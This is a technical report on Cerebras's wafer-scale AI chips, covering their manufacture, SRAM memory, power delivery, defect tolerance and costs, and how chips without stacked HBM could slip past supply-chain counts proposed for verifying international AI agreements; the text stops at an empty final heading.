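# Wafer-scale AI chips as a way to do without stacked memory and interposers

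## How AI chips get their memory, and why verifiers watch that step

A wafer-scale chip is a processor that covers most of a silicon wafer, the 300 mm disc on which factories make computer chips. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into dozens or hundreds of chips and package each one separately. For artificial intelligence (AI), they also place the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and connect the two through an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. A wafer-scale chip has room for a lot of fast memory on the same silicon as its processing circuits, so it can do without the stacks and the interposer. The American company Cerebras sells chips of this kind, and the carmaker Tesla built a related machine, Dojo.

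Stacks and interposers also matter to people who study how states might verify an agreement to limit AI development. Several have proposed counting AI chips at the factory, and only a handful of companies make the stacks and join them to processors. A count at those companies would miss a chip that uses neither part.

### Wafers, dies and defects

A chip factory uses light to print circuits onto a wafer, one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle a lithography machine can expose at once, called the reticle field, is about 858 mm², or roughly 26 by 33 mm. A saw later cuts the wafer along the narrow strips between rectangles, called scribe lines, and each resulting piece of silicon is a die. An ordinary die therefore cannot be larger than about 858 mm². *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) presents this as the limit Cerebras set out to get past. AI processors are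 already close to this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that one wafer gives only dozens of them.

Dust and process errors leave defects scattered across every wafer, and a single one in the wrong place can ruin a die. The yield, or share of dies that work, depends heavily on die size. Suppose a wafer has twenty defects. They can spoil at most twenty dies, which is about 3% of the total if the wafer holds 600 small dies but a third if it holds 60 large ones. Xie and colleagues put the typical yield of dense processors near the reticle limit at well below 50%. A wafer-scale design keeps the wafer whole, so all twenty defects fall on one chip, which has to work despite them.

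### SRAM, DRAM and the memory stack

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in SRAM (static random-access memory), which is very fast. SRAM consists of ordinary logic transistors, usually six per bit, so the factory that makes the processor makes the SRAM on the same die. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor behind a single transistor. The charge leaks, so circuits have to refresh it many times a second. That makes DRAM slower, but each bit takes up much less room than in SRAM. The capacitors need their own manufacturing process, so DRAM comes from separate factories, mostly run by separate companies.

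SRAM needs far more silicon than DRAM to hold the same amount of data. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras's current wafer uses about half of its 46,225 mm² for SRAM, which holds 44 gigabytes (GB). That is roughly 1.9 megabytes per mm² of SRAM. A twelve-layer HBM stack holds 36 GB. Its footprint is about 8 by 11 mm, according to Lynskey's teaching slides, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, so it holds over 400 megabytes per mm² of footprint. Even after dividing by the twelve layers, the DRAM holds about eighteen times as much data per unit of silicon. Conventional large processors carry only a few hundred megabytes of SRAM and rely on DRAM for the rest.

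HBM is DRAM stacked in layers for speed. According to the engineering blogger manishklach, the manufacturer of a twelve-layer stack grinds each die down from about 700 micrometres to between 50 and 75, to expose the copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, at the back. (TrendForce, a market research firm, gives a thinner die, 30 to 50 micrometres.) A machine then stacks the dies on a base die of logic circuits and joins each to the next through solder bumps about 40 micrometres apart. Samsung and Micron put a film between the layers and bond every level with heat and pressure, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*, while SK Hynix melts the solder and seals the whole stack in a moulding compound in one step. One bad joint can ruin the whole stack, and a newcomer's yields can be very low.

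Stacked memory is fast because it has many data lines. An HBM3 stack has 1,024, each carrying 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 819 GB per second. In Lynskey's comparison, it takes eight graphics-card memory chips to get nearly that much, even with each line running almost four times as fast. HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, doubles the number of lines to 2,048.

The interposer can fit thousands of such wires into a space where an ordinary circuit board cannot, because it is a slice of silicon with wiring made by chip-factory methods. In the usual arrangement, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the processor die and the HBM stacks lie side by side on the interposer, which links them through short, dense connections. The dominant version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which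 also makes most of the world's advanced processor dies. Packaging cannot begin until the memory maker's stacks have arrived. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing then take about eight weeks.

### Why a large model needs both room and speed

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and it writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the processor has to fetch all the weights from memory again for each token, and uses each weight once per fetch.

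Take Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight it fills 140 GB. A current AI processor with eight HBM3E stacks has 288 GB, so the model fits. Each stack delivers about 1,229 GB per second, according to the encyclopedia article *High Bandwidth Memory*, and eight deliver about 9,800. One pass over the weights then takes

140 GB ÷ 9,800 GB per second ≈ 14 milliseconds,

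which limits a single user to about 70 tokens per second. The arithmetic needs far less time. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, 140 billion operations in all. Nvidia's H100, the processor that serves as the usual yardstick for AI computing, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and would be done in 0.14 milliseconds. With this memory attached, its arithmetic circuits would stand idle about 99% of the time.

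Operators recover much of that by serving many users together, since one pass over the weights can then produce a token for each of them. But each conversation also needs its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, so memory capacity becomes the limit. In Patel and Singh's table, the cache for Llama 3 70B reaches 42.9 GB at about 130,000 tokens, so the 148 GB left after the weights would hold three such conversations. Training processes many tokens per pass, which eases the demand for bandwidth, but it needs several times as much memory in total because it has to store gradients and other running totals alongside the weights.

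Fetching data from DRAM outside the chip also takes far more energy than computing on the chip. Patel and Singh cite figures of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. A design that keeps its weights in SRAM avoids most of that energy use, as long as the weights fit.

### The case for counting at the memory and packaging plants

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, split the enforcement of an AI agreement into separate jobs. Inspectors must prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring every newly made chip under monitoring, and find hidden chips.

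To track new chips, verifiers rely on the small number of companies that make them and their parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM. TSMC dominates CoWoS, and no other company offers packaging at comparable scale or yield. TSMC also makes almost all advanced processor dies, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print their finest layers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring production is feasible. In the regime they describe, inspectors follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production altogether, because there are so few plants.

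The proposals rely on monitoring this step because searching for hidden chips is much harder. Satellites can pick out a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. If every new chip is registered when it leaves the factory, inspectors have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some tracking of chip production. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this tracking could involve documenting every transfer of components along the supply chain and inspecting factories, with resident inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and stock audits. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial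 Superintelligence* (2025), lists HBM production among the first things to monitor.

Every AI chip needs a processor die, but verifiers watch memory and packaging because processor factories also make many other products, while a packaging line handles little except AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. Most of the other dies went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Packaging volumes are also smaller, at roughly 600,000 CoWoS wafers in the period, compared with 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers.

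Counting memory stacks also gives an upper bound on how many processors a country can have built. If each processor uses eight stacks, the bound is the number of stacks the country has obtained divided by eight. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just as new US export controls were closing that market. Those stacks would equip at most 875,000 processors. The shipments also show that buyers can stockpile stacks before the counting starts, which weakens the method.

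Three firms still make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research data reported by Jie (2026) in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. A fourth, the Chinese memory maker CXMT, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026, although only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Downing (2026) notes in *China's memory giants have a record year* that in late November no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Inspectors could easily add CXMT's plants to their list, but an unnamed supplier is a more serious problem for the count.

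### Chips without stacks

A complete list of HBM plants and packaging lines gives a complete count of AI chips only if every chip worth counting relies on them. This is mostly an unstated assumption in the verification literature. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes closest to stating it outright. It calls HBM joined to a processor by CoWoS "the basic blueprint for all advanced AI chips".

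Most AI chips now in production use stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but there are exceptions. Xie and colleagues group them as "SRAM machines", processors that keep a model's weights in on-chip SRAM. They include Cerebras's wafers and the much smaller chips of Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025. OpenAI has committed to buying 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras between 2026 and 2028 to run trained models. Even without a treaty to evade, buyers have reason to seek alternatives to HBM because it is scarce and expensive. It made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. An agreement that counted chips by their HBM would give some buyers another reason to choose chips without it.

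Part of Koopmanschap and Barten's argument still holds, because their regime follows chips from fabrication onward, and TSMC makes Cerebras's wafers, as it does nearly everyone else's. But these wafers bypass the two checkpoints where almost everything that passes through is an AI chip. Inspectors would have to rely on the processor factory, where about seven-eighths of the advanced output goes to other products, and the agreement would have to define controlled chips to include a wafer with no HBM on it.

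There are two kinds of wafer-scale processor. In a monolithic wafer-scale chip, the Cerebras approach, the manufacturer leaves the wafer uncut and runs wires across the scribe lines so that all the dies work as one processor. In a system-on-wafer, the approach of Tesla's Dojo, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies, and engineers test them and reassemble the working ones ("known-good dies") on a wafer-sized carrier that wires them together. This makes defects easier to deal with, but the dies go back through an advanced packaging plant, so a system-on-wafer still goes through one of the two checkpoints even if it uses no HBM.

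How much either family matters for verification depends a good deal on whether it can train frontier models, the most capable of their day. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison limit the computation used to train a model, and a machine that could only run finished models would threaten those limits less than one that could train a frontier one. Memory is the obvious obstacle to training, since each wafer has 44 GB, less than a third of what the weights of Llama 3 70B take up, and that model is small by current standards. The cost of coping with defects also matters because it affects how many wafers anyone would build. If wafer-scale machines prove practical for training, inspectors will need to know what traces they leave at the chip factory, in purchases of specialised power and cooling parts, and at the data centre.

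## Cerebras WSE-3: how a whole wafer is made into one chip

Cerebras sells one kind of chip, the Wafer-Scale Engine, now in its third generation (WSE-3). The WSE-3 is a square of silicon 215 mm on a side, about the size of a dinner plate. It came out in 2024 as the processor of a liquid-cooled computer, the CS-3. In August 2026 Cerebras announced a faster version, the WSE-3 Turbo, and a rack that holds three of them, the CS-4.

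Cerebras has no chip factory. According to the prospectus for its stock-market listing (Cerebras, 2026), TSMC makes the wafers, and the packaging company ASE adds further wiring on top. Cerebras packages and tests each wafer in Sunnyvale, California. Contract manufacturers then build the computer around it, and Cerebras runs the final tests.

### Printing 84 fields that join up

TSMC makes the WSE-3 on its 5 nm process. The lithography machine prints the same pattern 84 times, in a grid of 12 columns and 7 rows. The finished square chip measures 46,225 mm², so each copy of the pattern, called a field, takes up about 550 mm² (roughly 18 by 31 mm), well under the 858 mm² limit for one exposure. Each field contains more than 10,000 working cores, which are very small processors, each with about 49 kilobytes of SRAM beside it.

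Every chip has layers of metal wiring above its transistors, and these normally stop short of the scribe line, the strip between chips where factories put test structures. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* reports that Cerebras and TSMC found a way to continue the metal across this strip for the first-generation chip. Neighbouring exposure fields overlap slightly, so wires in one connect directly to wires in the next. The signal travels less than a millimetre, and sending it takes about a tenth of the power of a link between separate chips.

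On the finished wafer, each core passes messages to its neighbours over a grid of wires that continues across the field boundaries. TSMC makes these connections during normal fabrication, so nobody has to join the fields afterwards.

The connections line up only if all 84 exposures are identical, because the wires on one field's right edge have to meet those on its neighbour's left edge. Xie and colleagues explain that this causes a problem for the high-speed transceivers that send data off a chip, which designers like to put along its outer edge. Any transceiver in the pattern appears in all 84 fields, and most of the copies would sit in the middle of the wafer, where they could not reach the outside and would leave holes in the grid of cores. Changing the pattern for the outer fields would mean swapping reticles on a half-printed wafer, which Xie and colleagues consider unworkable.

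The WSE-3 therefore has little bandwidth off the wafer. It can move 150 GB per second in and out, less than a fifth of what one HBM3 stack delivers. Nvidia's processors have about 130 times as much off-chip bandwidth per millimetre of chip edge.

Cerebras works around the wafer's defects with spare cores and custom wiring masks. It cuts away only the curved margins outside the square chip, about a third of the wafer.

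### Packaging a piece of silicon that wide

ASE deposits redistribution layers, extra wiring that connects the chip's fine contacts to larger, more widely spaced ones. The wafer then goes to Sunnyvale, where Cerebras has to attach it to a circuit board without breaking it.

The difficulty is that silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts when heated. For each degree Celsius, silicon grows by about 2.6 millionths of its length and a typical circuit board by about 15 millionths. If both warm by 50 degrees, the silicon grows by about 0.03 mm across 215 mm and the board by about 0.16 mm, a mismatch of 0.13 mm. For an ordinary large die, 29 mm across, the mismatch is less than 0.02 mm, and the package can absorb it. Cerebras found that on a whole wafer the stress caused cracks.

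Cerebras engineers put a custom connector between the wafer and the board. It flexes as the two move against each other and keeps the electrical contacts closed. Xie and colleagues describe the CS-3's version as an elastomer socket, a rubbery contact layer used instead of rigid solder joints. The edges needed the most care because they move furthest.

A copper cold plate with fine water channels sits against the wafer's other face. Copper also expands at a different rate from silicon, so Cerebras polishes the side of the plate that touches the wafer and presses the two together without fixing them. They can then slide against each other and still conduct heat. The cold plate, wafer, connector and circuit board together form what Cerebras calls the engine block. No packaging company had tools for aligning and handling parts of this size, so Cerebras had to develop its own.

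### Bringing in 25 kilowatts

The wafer in a CS-3 draws about 25 kW at roughly 1 volt, so its current is around 25,000 amperes. An ordinary circuit board brings current in from the side through flat layers of copper. The copper would have to be impractically thick to carry this much current across 215 mm.

Cerebras brings the power in from behind instead, at right angles to the wafer. Twelve power supplies deliver current at about 50 volts to twelve distribution boards, and each board feeds a row of seven converter modules from the American company Vicor, for a total of 84 modules, one behind each field. The voltage is reduced to 12 volts and then, in the modules on the back of the circuit board, to about 1 volt. Each module has to supply only about 300 amperes, and the current travels only a short distance at low voltage, where losses are worst.

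Nearly all of this power turns into heat, about 54 watts per square centimetre. Air cooling would not work. Large processors usually spread heat with a sealed chamber in which a fluid evaporates and then seeps back through a wick. A chamber as wide as a wafer would dry out before the fluid got back.

About 100 litres of water a minute pass through the CS-3, so 25 kW of heat warms the water by less than 4°C. In a letter in the prospectus, Cerebras's founders say nobody knew how to solve the problem of water warming up before it reaches the far side of the chip. The high flow solves this problem, but per kilowatt it is nearly three times the flow Nvidia specifies for its liquid-cooled racks.

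Contract manufacturers install the engine block in the CS-3 along with pumps, power supplies and twelve converters that change the wafer's signals into ordinary Ethernet. In a test called burn-in, Cerebras then runs the finished machine for an extended period to catch parts that fail early.

### The Turbo: the same silicon at twice the speed

The WSE-3 Turbo uses the same wafer design. Cerebras doubled the clock speed, and almost everything that depends on the clock doubled with it.

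| | WSE-3 (2024) | WSE-3 Turbo (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Process | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 5 nm |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Active cores | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 21 PB/s | 43 PB/s |
| Bandwidth between cores | 26.8 PB/s | 53.5 PB/s |
| Bandwidth off the wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Advertised 16-bit speed (sparse) | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops |
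| Dense 16-bit speed | 15.6 petaflops | 31.3 petaflops |
| Power | about 23–27 kW | about 42–45 kW |

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. At 21 PB per second, the cores can read the whole 44 GB in about two microseconds. An HBM accelerator with 288 GB takes about 29 milliseconds to read its memory once.

The number of SRAM cells on the wafer is fixed, so the memory did not grow. A new manufacturing process might not have helped much, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras went from 18 GB on its first chip to 40 GB on its second, but the move from 7 nm to 5 nm added only 4 GB, even though the number of transistors rose by about half.

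Cerebras has not published a power figure for the Turbo wafer, and estimates differ. *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026), from the hardware site ServeTheHome, estimates 54 kW. It doubles the site's own 27 kW figure for the WSE-3, based on Cerebras's remark about delivering twice the power. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) puts the whole three-wafer rack at 125 to 135 kW, or at most 45 kW per wafer. This lower estimate is more likely to be right because it comes from a figure for the actual rack.

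Either figure is surprisingly low for a doubled clock. A chip's power use rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. Faster clocks usually need a higher voltage, so doubling the speed tends to far more than double the power. Cerebras avoided most of that increase by changing how the current reaches the wafer. According to Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), the CS-4's last voltage converters are about 0.5 mm from the silicon, with no circuit board in between, compared with about 50 mm in a typical GPU system. Less voltage is lost on the way, and the wafer can take nearly twice the power at almost the same voltage.

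The final power path therefore no longer includes the circuit board from the CS-3's four-layer stack. Each wafer now stands upright in a removable unit, the "backpack", with power on one face, cooling on the other and network modules along the top and bottom edges. Cerebras says the new design has half as many components as the CS-3, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Some assembly now happens at the customer's site, where technicians install the front of the rack, with its power supplies, and then slot in the backpacks.

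### Why 125 petaflops means 15.6

A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. Cerebras's advertised figures count operations that the chip does not carry out. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so a core that recognises a zero can skip the multiplication. Suppose that seven of every eight weights in a model are zero. A core that skips all the zeros finishes in an eighth of the time, and Cerebras credits it with all eight multiplications. This is 8:1 sparsity, and Cerebras assumes the unstructured kind, in which the zeros can be anywhere. Without it, the WSE-3's speed is

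125 petaflops ÷ 8 ≈ 15.6 petaflops,

and the Turbo's is about 31.3. These are the dense figures. They are the right ones for most large language models, because very few of their weights are exactly zero unless a developer has deliberately pruned them.

Nvidia also quotes sparse speeds, but at a ratio of 2:1, and it publishes dense speeds as well. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras leaves the dense figure out of its public marketing for the chip. This can make comparisons misleading. The product page *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) lists the Turbo as having 56 times as much compute as Nvidia's B300. Dividing the Turbo's 250 petaflops by 56 gives about 4.5, which is Nvidia's 16-bit rating for the B300 with 2:1 sparsity. The comparison therefore uses 8:1 sparsity for the Turbo and 2:1 for the B300. On dense speed, the Turbo is about 14 times as fast.

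The ratio has also changed between generations. Cerebras assumed 10:1 for the WSE-2, which it advertised at 75 petaflops, so its dense speed was 7.5 petaflops. The WSE-3's dense speed was slightly more than twice that, a bigger improvement than the increase in the advertised figures.

An H100 performs 0.989 petaflops dense, so a WSE-3 matches about 16 H100s in arithmetic and a Turbo about 32. Both do less arithmetic for their area than the H100, whose 814 mm² processor die comes from a closely related TSMC process. The H100 delivers about 1.2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, compared with 0.34 trillion for the WSE-3 and 0.68 trillion for the Turbo. SRAM takes up half of the wafer, and the small cores that help with defects are less efficient than a GPU's large arithmetic units. Cerebras saves on memory stacks, but for the same dense speed it needs 3.6 times as much of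 TSMC's advanced processor silicon with the WSE-3, or 1.8 times with the Turbo.

### Which manufacturing steps go, stay and appear

An accelerator with eight twelve-layer HBM stacks contains 96 DRAM dies, eight base dies, an interposer and one or two processor dies. In a Cerebras engine block, one piece of silicon does all the computing and holds all the fast memory.

| Step | HBM accelerator | Cerebras wafer |
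|---|---|---|
| Make masks and print logic wafers | Usually TSMC | TSMC |
| Run wires across scribe lines | No such step | TSMC (new) |
| Make, thin and stack DRAM dies | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Removed |
| Test the logic | Chipmaker or test contractor, die by die | Cerebras does the final wafer test |
| Cut the wafer into dies | Chipmaker or packaging firm | Removed, except for trimming the edges |
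| Make the interposer | Usually TSMC | Removed |
| Place dies and stacks on the interposer | Usually TSMC | Removed |
| Add outer wiring and contacts | TSMC or a packaging firm | ASE |
| Join wafer, flexible connector and cold plate | No such step | Cerebras (new) |
| Supply power modules matched to the wafer | No such step | Vicor, for the CS-3 (new) |
| Assemble the computer | Contract manufacturers | Contract manufacturers, with final burn-in by Cerebras |

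In its second-quarter 2026 results, Cerebras (2026) told investors that it uses no HBM, CoWoS packaging or 3 nm fabrication, and called this an advantage because all three are in short supply. A listed company can be taken to court for misleading investors, so this statement is more trustworthy than a product page. Xie and colleagues' breakdown of the CS-3's parts is also consistent with it.

The installation still contains DRAM. Each CS-3 comes with a separate server that holds 6 terabytes of DDR5, the ordinary memory found in data-centre servers, to store intermediate results that do not fit on the wafer. DDR5 comes in plug-in modules and needs neither stacking nor an interposer, but it is far too slow to replace the SRAM.

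Cerebras still needs the most demanding step, fabrication in a 5 nm factory with EUV lithography and full sets of masks, and it depends on TSMC for all its wafers. It also uses a packaging company, ASE, which handles the wafers before they reach Sunnyvale. But ASE only adds wiring to a single piece of silicon, which is closer to the routine finishing of ordinary processor wafers than to CoWoS.

Cerebras packages the wafers itself in Sunnyvale. This is the most unusual step in making the chip, and until recently the company did it on a small scale. Its headquarters in the city covers about 6,300 m². Cerebras now plans to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026 and has added production lines at three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. It has not said which steps those lines perform. Under the division of labour in the prospectus, they would assemble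 computers, while the wafers would still be packaged in Sunnyvale.

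## Cerebras WSE-3: how defects are handled and what that costs

Trilogy Systems tried to make a wafer-sized processor before Cerebras did. The computer designer Gene Amdahl, his son Carl and the finance executive Clifford Madden founded the company in 1980 to build a mainframe from chips about 64 mm on a side, about ten times as wide as ordinary chips of the time. Trilogy raised more than $100 million but never finished the chip.

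Gene Amdahl gives his own account of Trilogy in Amdahl and Anderson's *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007). Trilogy made every logic gate in triplicate. Engineers could test the three copies and disconnect one or two bad ones, so a gate failed only if all three were faulty. The company built its own factory because some of its manufacturing steps were unusual, and heavy rain delayed construction and raised costs. The last unsolved problem was that etching fluid leaked between the layers of wiring. Amdahl expected to need two more rounds of making the chip, finding the leaks and changing the masks. This would take about 24 months, which was about how long Trilogy's money would last, so none would be left for selling the chip. Trilogy had successfully made three-quarters of a wafer by then, but it gave up and spent its remaining money on another computer company.

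Amdahl said that if he could start again, he would first offer to pay an established chipmaker to solve the unusual steps. Cerebras took a similar route and spent more than two years developing its lithography with TSMC, according to AIwire (2019). Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told The Next Platform that Amdahl took an architecture he liked and tried to bring it to wafer scale, while Cerebras chose one to suit the wafer. That choice makes defects easier to work around. The circuits in a mainframe processor do many different jobs, so each needs its own spares, but Cerebras's cores are identical, so one spare can replace any core near it.

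### The odds of a perfect wafer

Suppose defects land on a wafer independently, at an average density *D*. The number that fall on a chip of area *A* then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare random events, and the chance of having none at all is

Y = e^(−D × A).

In *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), Cerebras puts the defect density of TSMC's 5 nm process at about 0.001 per mm². At that density, an H100-sized die (814 mm²) has 0.814 defects on average, and e^(−0.814) ≈ 44% of such dies have none. The WSE-3, at 46,225 mm², has an average of 46.2 defects, and the chance of it having none is e^(−46.2), or about 1 in 10^20.

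### Small cores and extra wires

Each WSE-3 core takes up about 0.05 mm², roughly 1% of the area of an H100 core. A defect usually ruins the core it lands in, so each defect wastes less working silicon when cores are smaller.

Dead cores also leave holes in the grid. Programs are easier to lay out on a regular grid, where every row and every column has the same number of cores, so Cerebras designed the wiring to close the holes. A Cerebras patent, *Processor element redundancy for accelerated deep learning* (Lie, James and colleagues, 2022), describes six wires per core in addition to the usual four to its neighbours. Two skip the core directly above or below and connect to the one beyond it. The other four run diagonally to cores in the columns on either side, one row up or down. If the core to the right is dead, a message can go to the core just above or below the dead one instead. Messages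 take the same time over either kind of wire, one clock cycle in some versions of the design, so using the extra wires does not change the timing.

Small switches in each core select which wires the core uses. After fabrication, engineers test the wafer and record the position of every bad core in a failure map. Software then finds a regular grid that avoids the bad cores, and the computer loads the switch settings when it starts. Operators can test again in the data centre and update the map if more cores have failed. In its talk *Building a Wafer-Scale Deep Learning Chip*, Cerebras listed such repairs as a bonus of having many small cores.

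### Cerebras's comparison with the H100

Cerebras compared one WSE-3 with a wafer of H100-sized dies to show the benefit of small cores. It counted 72 dies on the wafer, with a total area of 58,608 mm² and 59 expected defects. It assumed that each defect disables a separate core of 6.2 mm², for a loss of 361 mm². The 46 defects on a WSE-3 disable 46 much smaller cores, for a loss of 2.2 mm². Cerebras concluded that the H100-sized dies lose 164 times as much silicon.

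The figure of 6.2 mm² per H100 core is too high, because the die's 144 cores would then cover 893 mm², more than the whole die. Cerebras seems to have divided the die's area by the 132 cores that Nvidia leaves switched on. Dividing by all 144 gives at most 5.7 mm² per core and a loss of about 330 mm². Cerebras acknowledges that the true core is smaller, because caches, memory controllers and internal wiring may take up as much as half of a chip. It also notes that a cluster of defects can overwhelm the spares and disable a whole chip, but the comparison does not account for this.

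A bigger problem is that both companies also disable some working cores. Nvidia switches off 12 of the H100's 144 cores, or 8.3%, on every die it sells as the full product. Cerebras builds 970,000 cores and activates 900,000, switching off 7.2%. Cerebras's 164-fold advantage therefore shrinks to a difference of about one percentage point in the share of cores that customers can use.

The comparison also leaves out the edge of the wafer. Small rectangles fill a circle better than one large square does, and the 72 dies cover 12,383 mm² more than the WSE-3, over thirty times the area Cerebras says those dies lose to defects. Excluding disabled cores, Cerebras gets about 42,900 mm² of working silicon from a wafer, and Nvidia would get about 53,700 mm² if every die were saleable. Nvidia would have to discard a fifth of its dies before Cerebras got more working silicon per wafer. Spare cores make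 it possible to manufacture the wafer-scale chip at a reasonable yield, but these figures do not show that it makes better use of silicon.

### Why 70,000 cores are held back for 46 defects

The WSE-3 has about 1,500 idle cores for every defect Cerebras expects. The company's first chip, made on an older and more mature process, had far fewer. WikiChip Fuse put that chip's spares at 1 to 1.5% of its cores.

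Much of the reserve is needed because the grid must be regular. If one column contains a dead core, every other column must also lose one, or the rows will not match. Lie and colleagues describe marking healthy cores "as if defective" for this reason. In their worked example, a small field of 63 cores has six bad ones, and software turns it into a regular grid of 45, leaving 12 good cores idle. Without the extra wires, software would have to remove a whole row or column for each defect. In another of their examples, this would remove 15 of 63 cores because two are bad.

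Spare cores also come in whole rows. One version in the patent sets aside three rows in each field, two of them because screws pass through the wafer at the corners of the fields and destroy the cores there. In a 50-row field, the size of one of the patent's larger examples, three rows are already 6% of the cores. The patent dates from Cerebras's first chip, and the company has not published the layout of the WSE-3's spares.

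In *Cerebras WSE-3*, an independent simulation, Lal guesses that each of the 84 fields has 170 rows of 68 cores, with 12 rows set aside as spares. This layout reproduces the published totals almost exactly. But an average field has only about half a defect, so one or two spare rows would nearly always be enough for faults scattered at random, and the other ten or so must have another purpose.

One likely reason is that dead cores can occur in clusters. Lie and colleagues propose handling a cluster by removing every row and column it touches. In Lal's layout, a row is about 0.18 mm high, so 12 spare rows would let Cerebras remove a damaged patch about 2 mm high.

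Another reason to disable cores is speed. Transistors vary across a wafer, and some cores work correctly only at a lower clock speed or a higher voltage. Under the patent, a core counts as defective if it cannot run at an acceptable frequency, voltage or current, even if nothing in it is broken. By switching off the slowest cores, Cerebras can run the others faster. The Turbo has 900,000 active cores at twice the clock speed, which suggests that there are enough spare cores to allow a stricter speed test.

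Cerebras also sells every wafer with the same number of active cores, so it needs enough spare cores for the worst wafer it is willing to sell. On an average wafer, most of the spares work. On the first chip, unneeded spares stayed switched off, according to WikiChip Fuse.

### Custom masks for each batch

Xie and colleagues report that each batch of wafers also gets its own set of masks for the upper metal layers, with wiring that avoids that batch's defective parts. They explain that one set can serve a whole batch because wafers made together vary less than wafers from different batches.

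Custom masks seem poorly suited to random defects, which fall in different places on every wafer, even within a batch. A mask also prints the same pattern in all 84 fields, so a detour drawn for one dead core would appear 84 times on every wafer, almost always around healthy cores. Custom masks would make more sense for faults that repeat, such as a spot in the pattern that prints badly, or cores that come out slow in the same part of each field. Trilogy planned to change its masks to address a manufacturing fault of this kind.

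Only one source appears to have reported the batch-specific masks. steve.blog's *Cerebras AI Wafer* (2026), a short post with a close-up of the chip, confirms only that the fields connect through the upper metal layers. The method in the patent uses switch settings for each wafer and needs no new masks, and Cerebras's 2025 article also describes rerouting on the finished chip. The company could be using both methods. Whether the masks exist also matters to inspectors, because ordering new ones for every batch would leave a record.

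Sources also disagree about what share of wafers is usable. In 2019 AIwire reported that Cerebras could use every wafer TSMC delivered, and Xie and colleagues put the share good enough for a production machine at nearly 100%. In 2025, Cerebras wrote that even fault-tolerant chips "will not yield close to 100%" in practice, but it may have meant such chips in general, and it gave no figure for its own.

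### What the defects cost in money

Xie and colleagues estimate that TSMC charges about $20,000 for a 5 nm wafer. If we assign that whole price to the square chip, the 7.2% of its cores that are switched off account for about $1,400 of it.

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a complete CS-3, including the server that holds its DDR5 memory, cost $450,000. The wafer is therefore about 4% of the total, and the idle cores are 0.3%. If the report is right, the custom masks add substantially to the price of the silicon, though Xie and colleagues give no figure for them. They estimate that Vicor's power modules cost nearly as much as everything Cerebras buys from TSMC. The custom cooling, the in-house packaging and the twelve converters for network signals account for much of the rest.

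The estimate was $350,000 before memory prices rose in late 2025. The $100,000 increase comes from ordinary DRAM and is five times the price of the wafer, so memory prices still affect Cerebras even though it does not use HBM.

Because the wafer is a small part of the system's cost, Cerebras could afford to lose quite a few. If half of all wafers failed, each good one would cost $40,000 in silicon, and the system would cost about 4% more. This assumes that testing catches the bad wafers before packaging. If a wafer cracks or fails afterwards, the expensive work done on it is lost too.

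### A factory with five times as many defects

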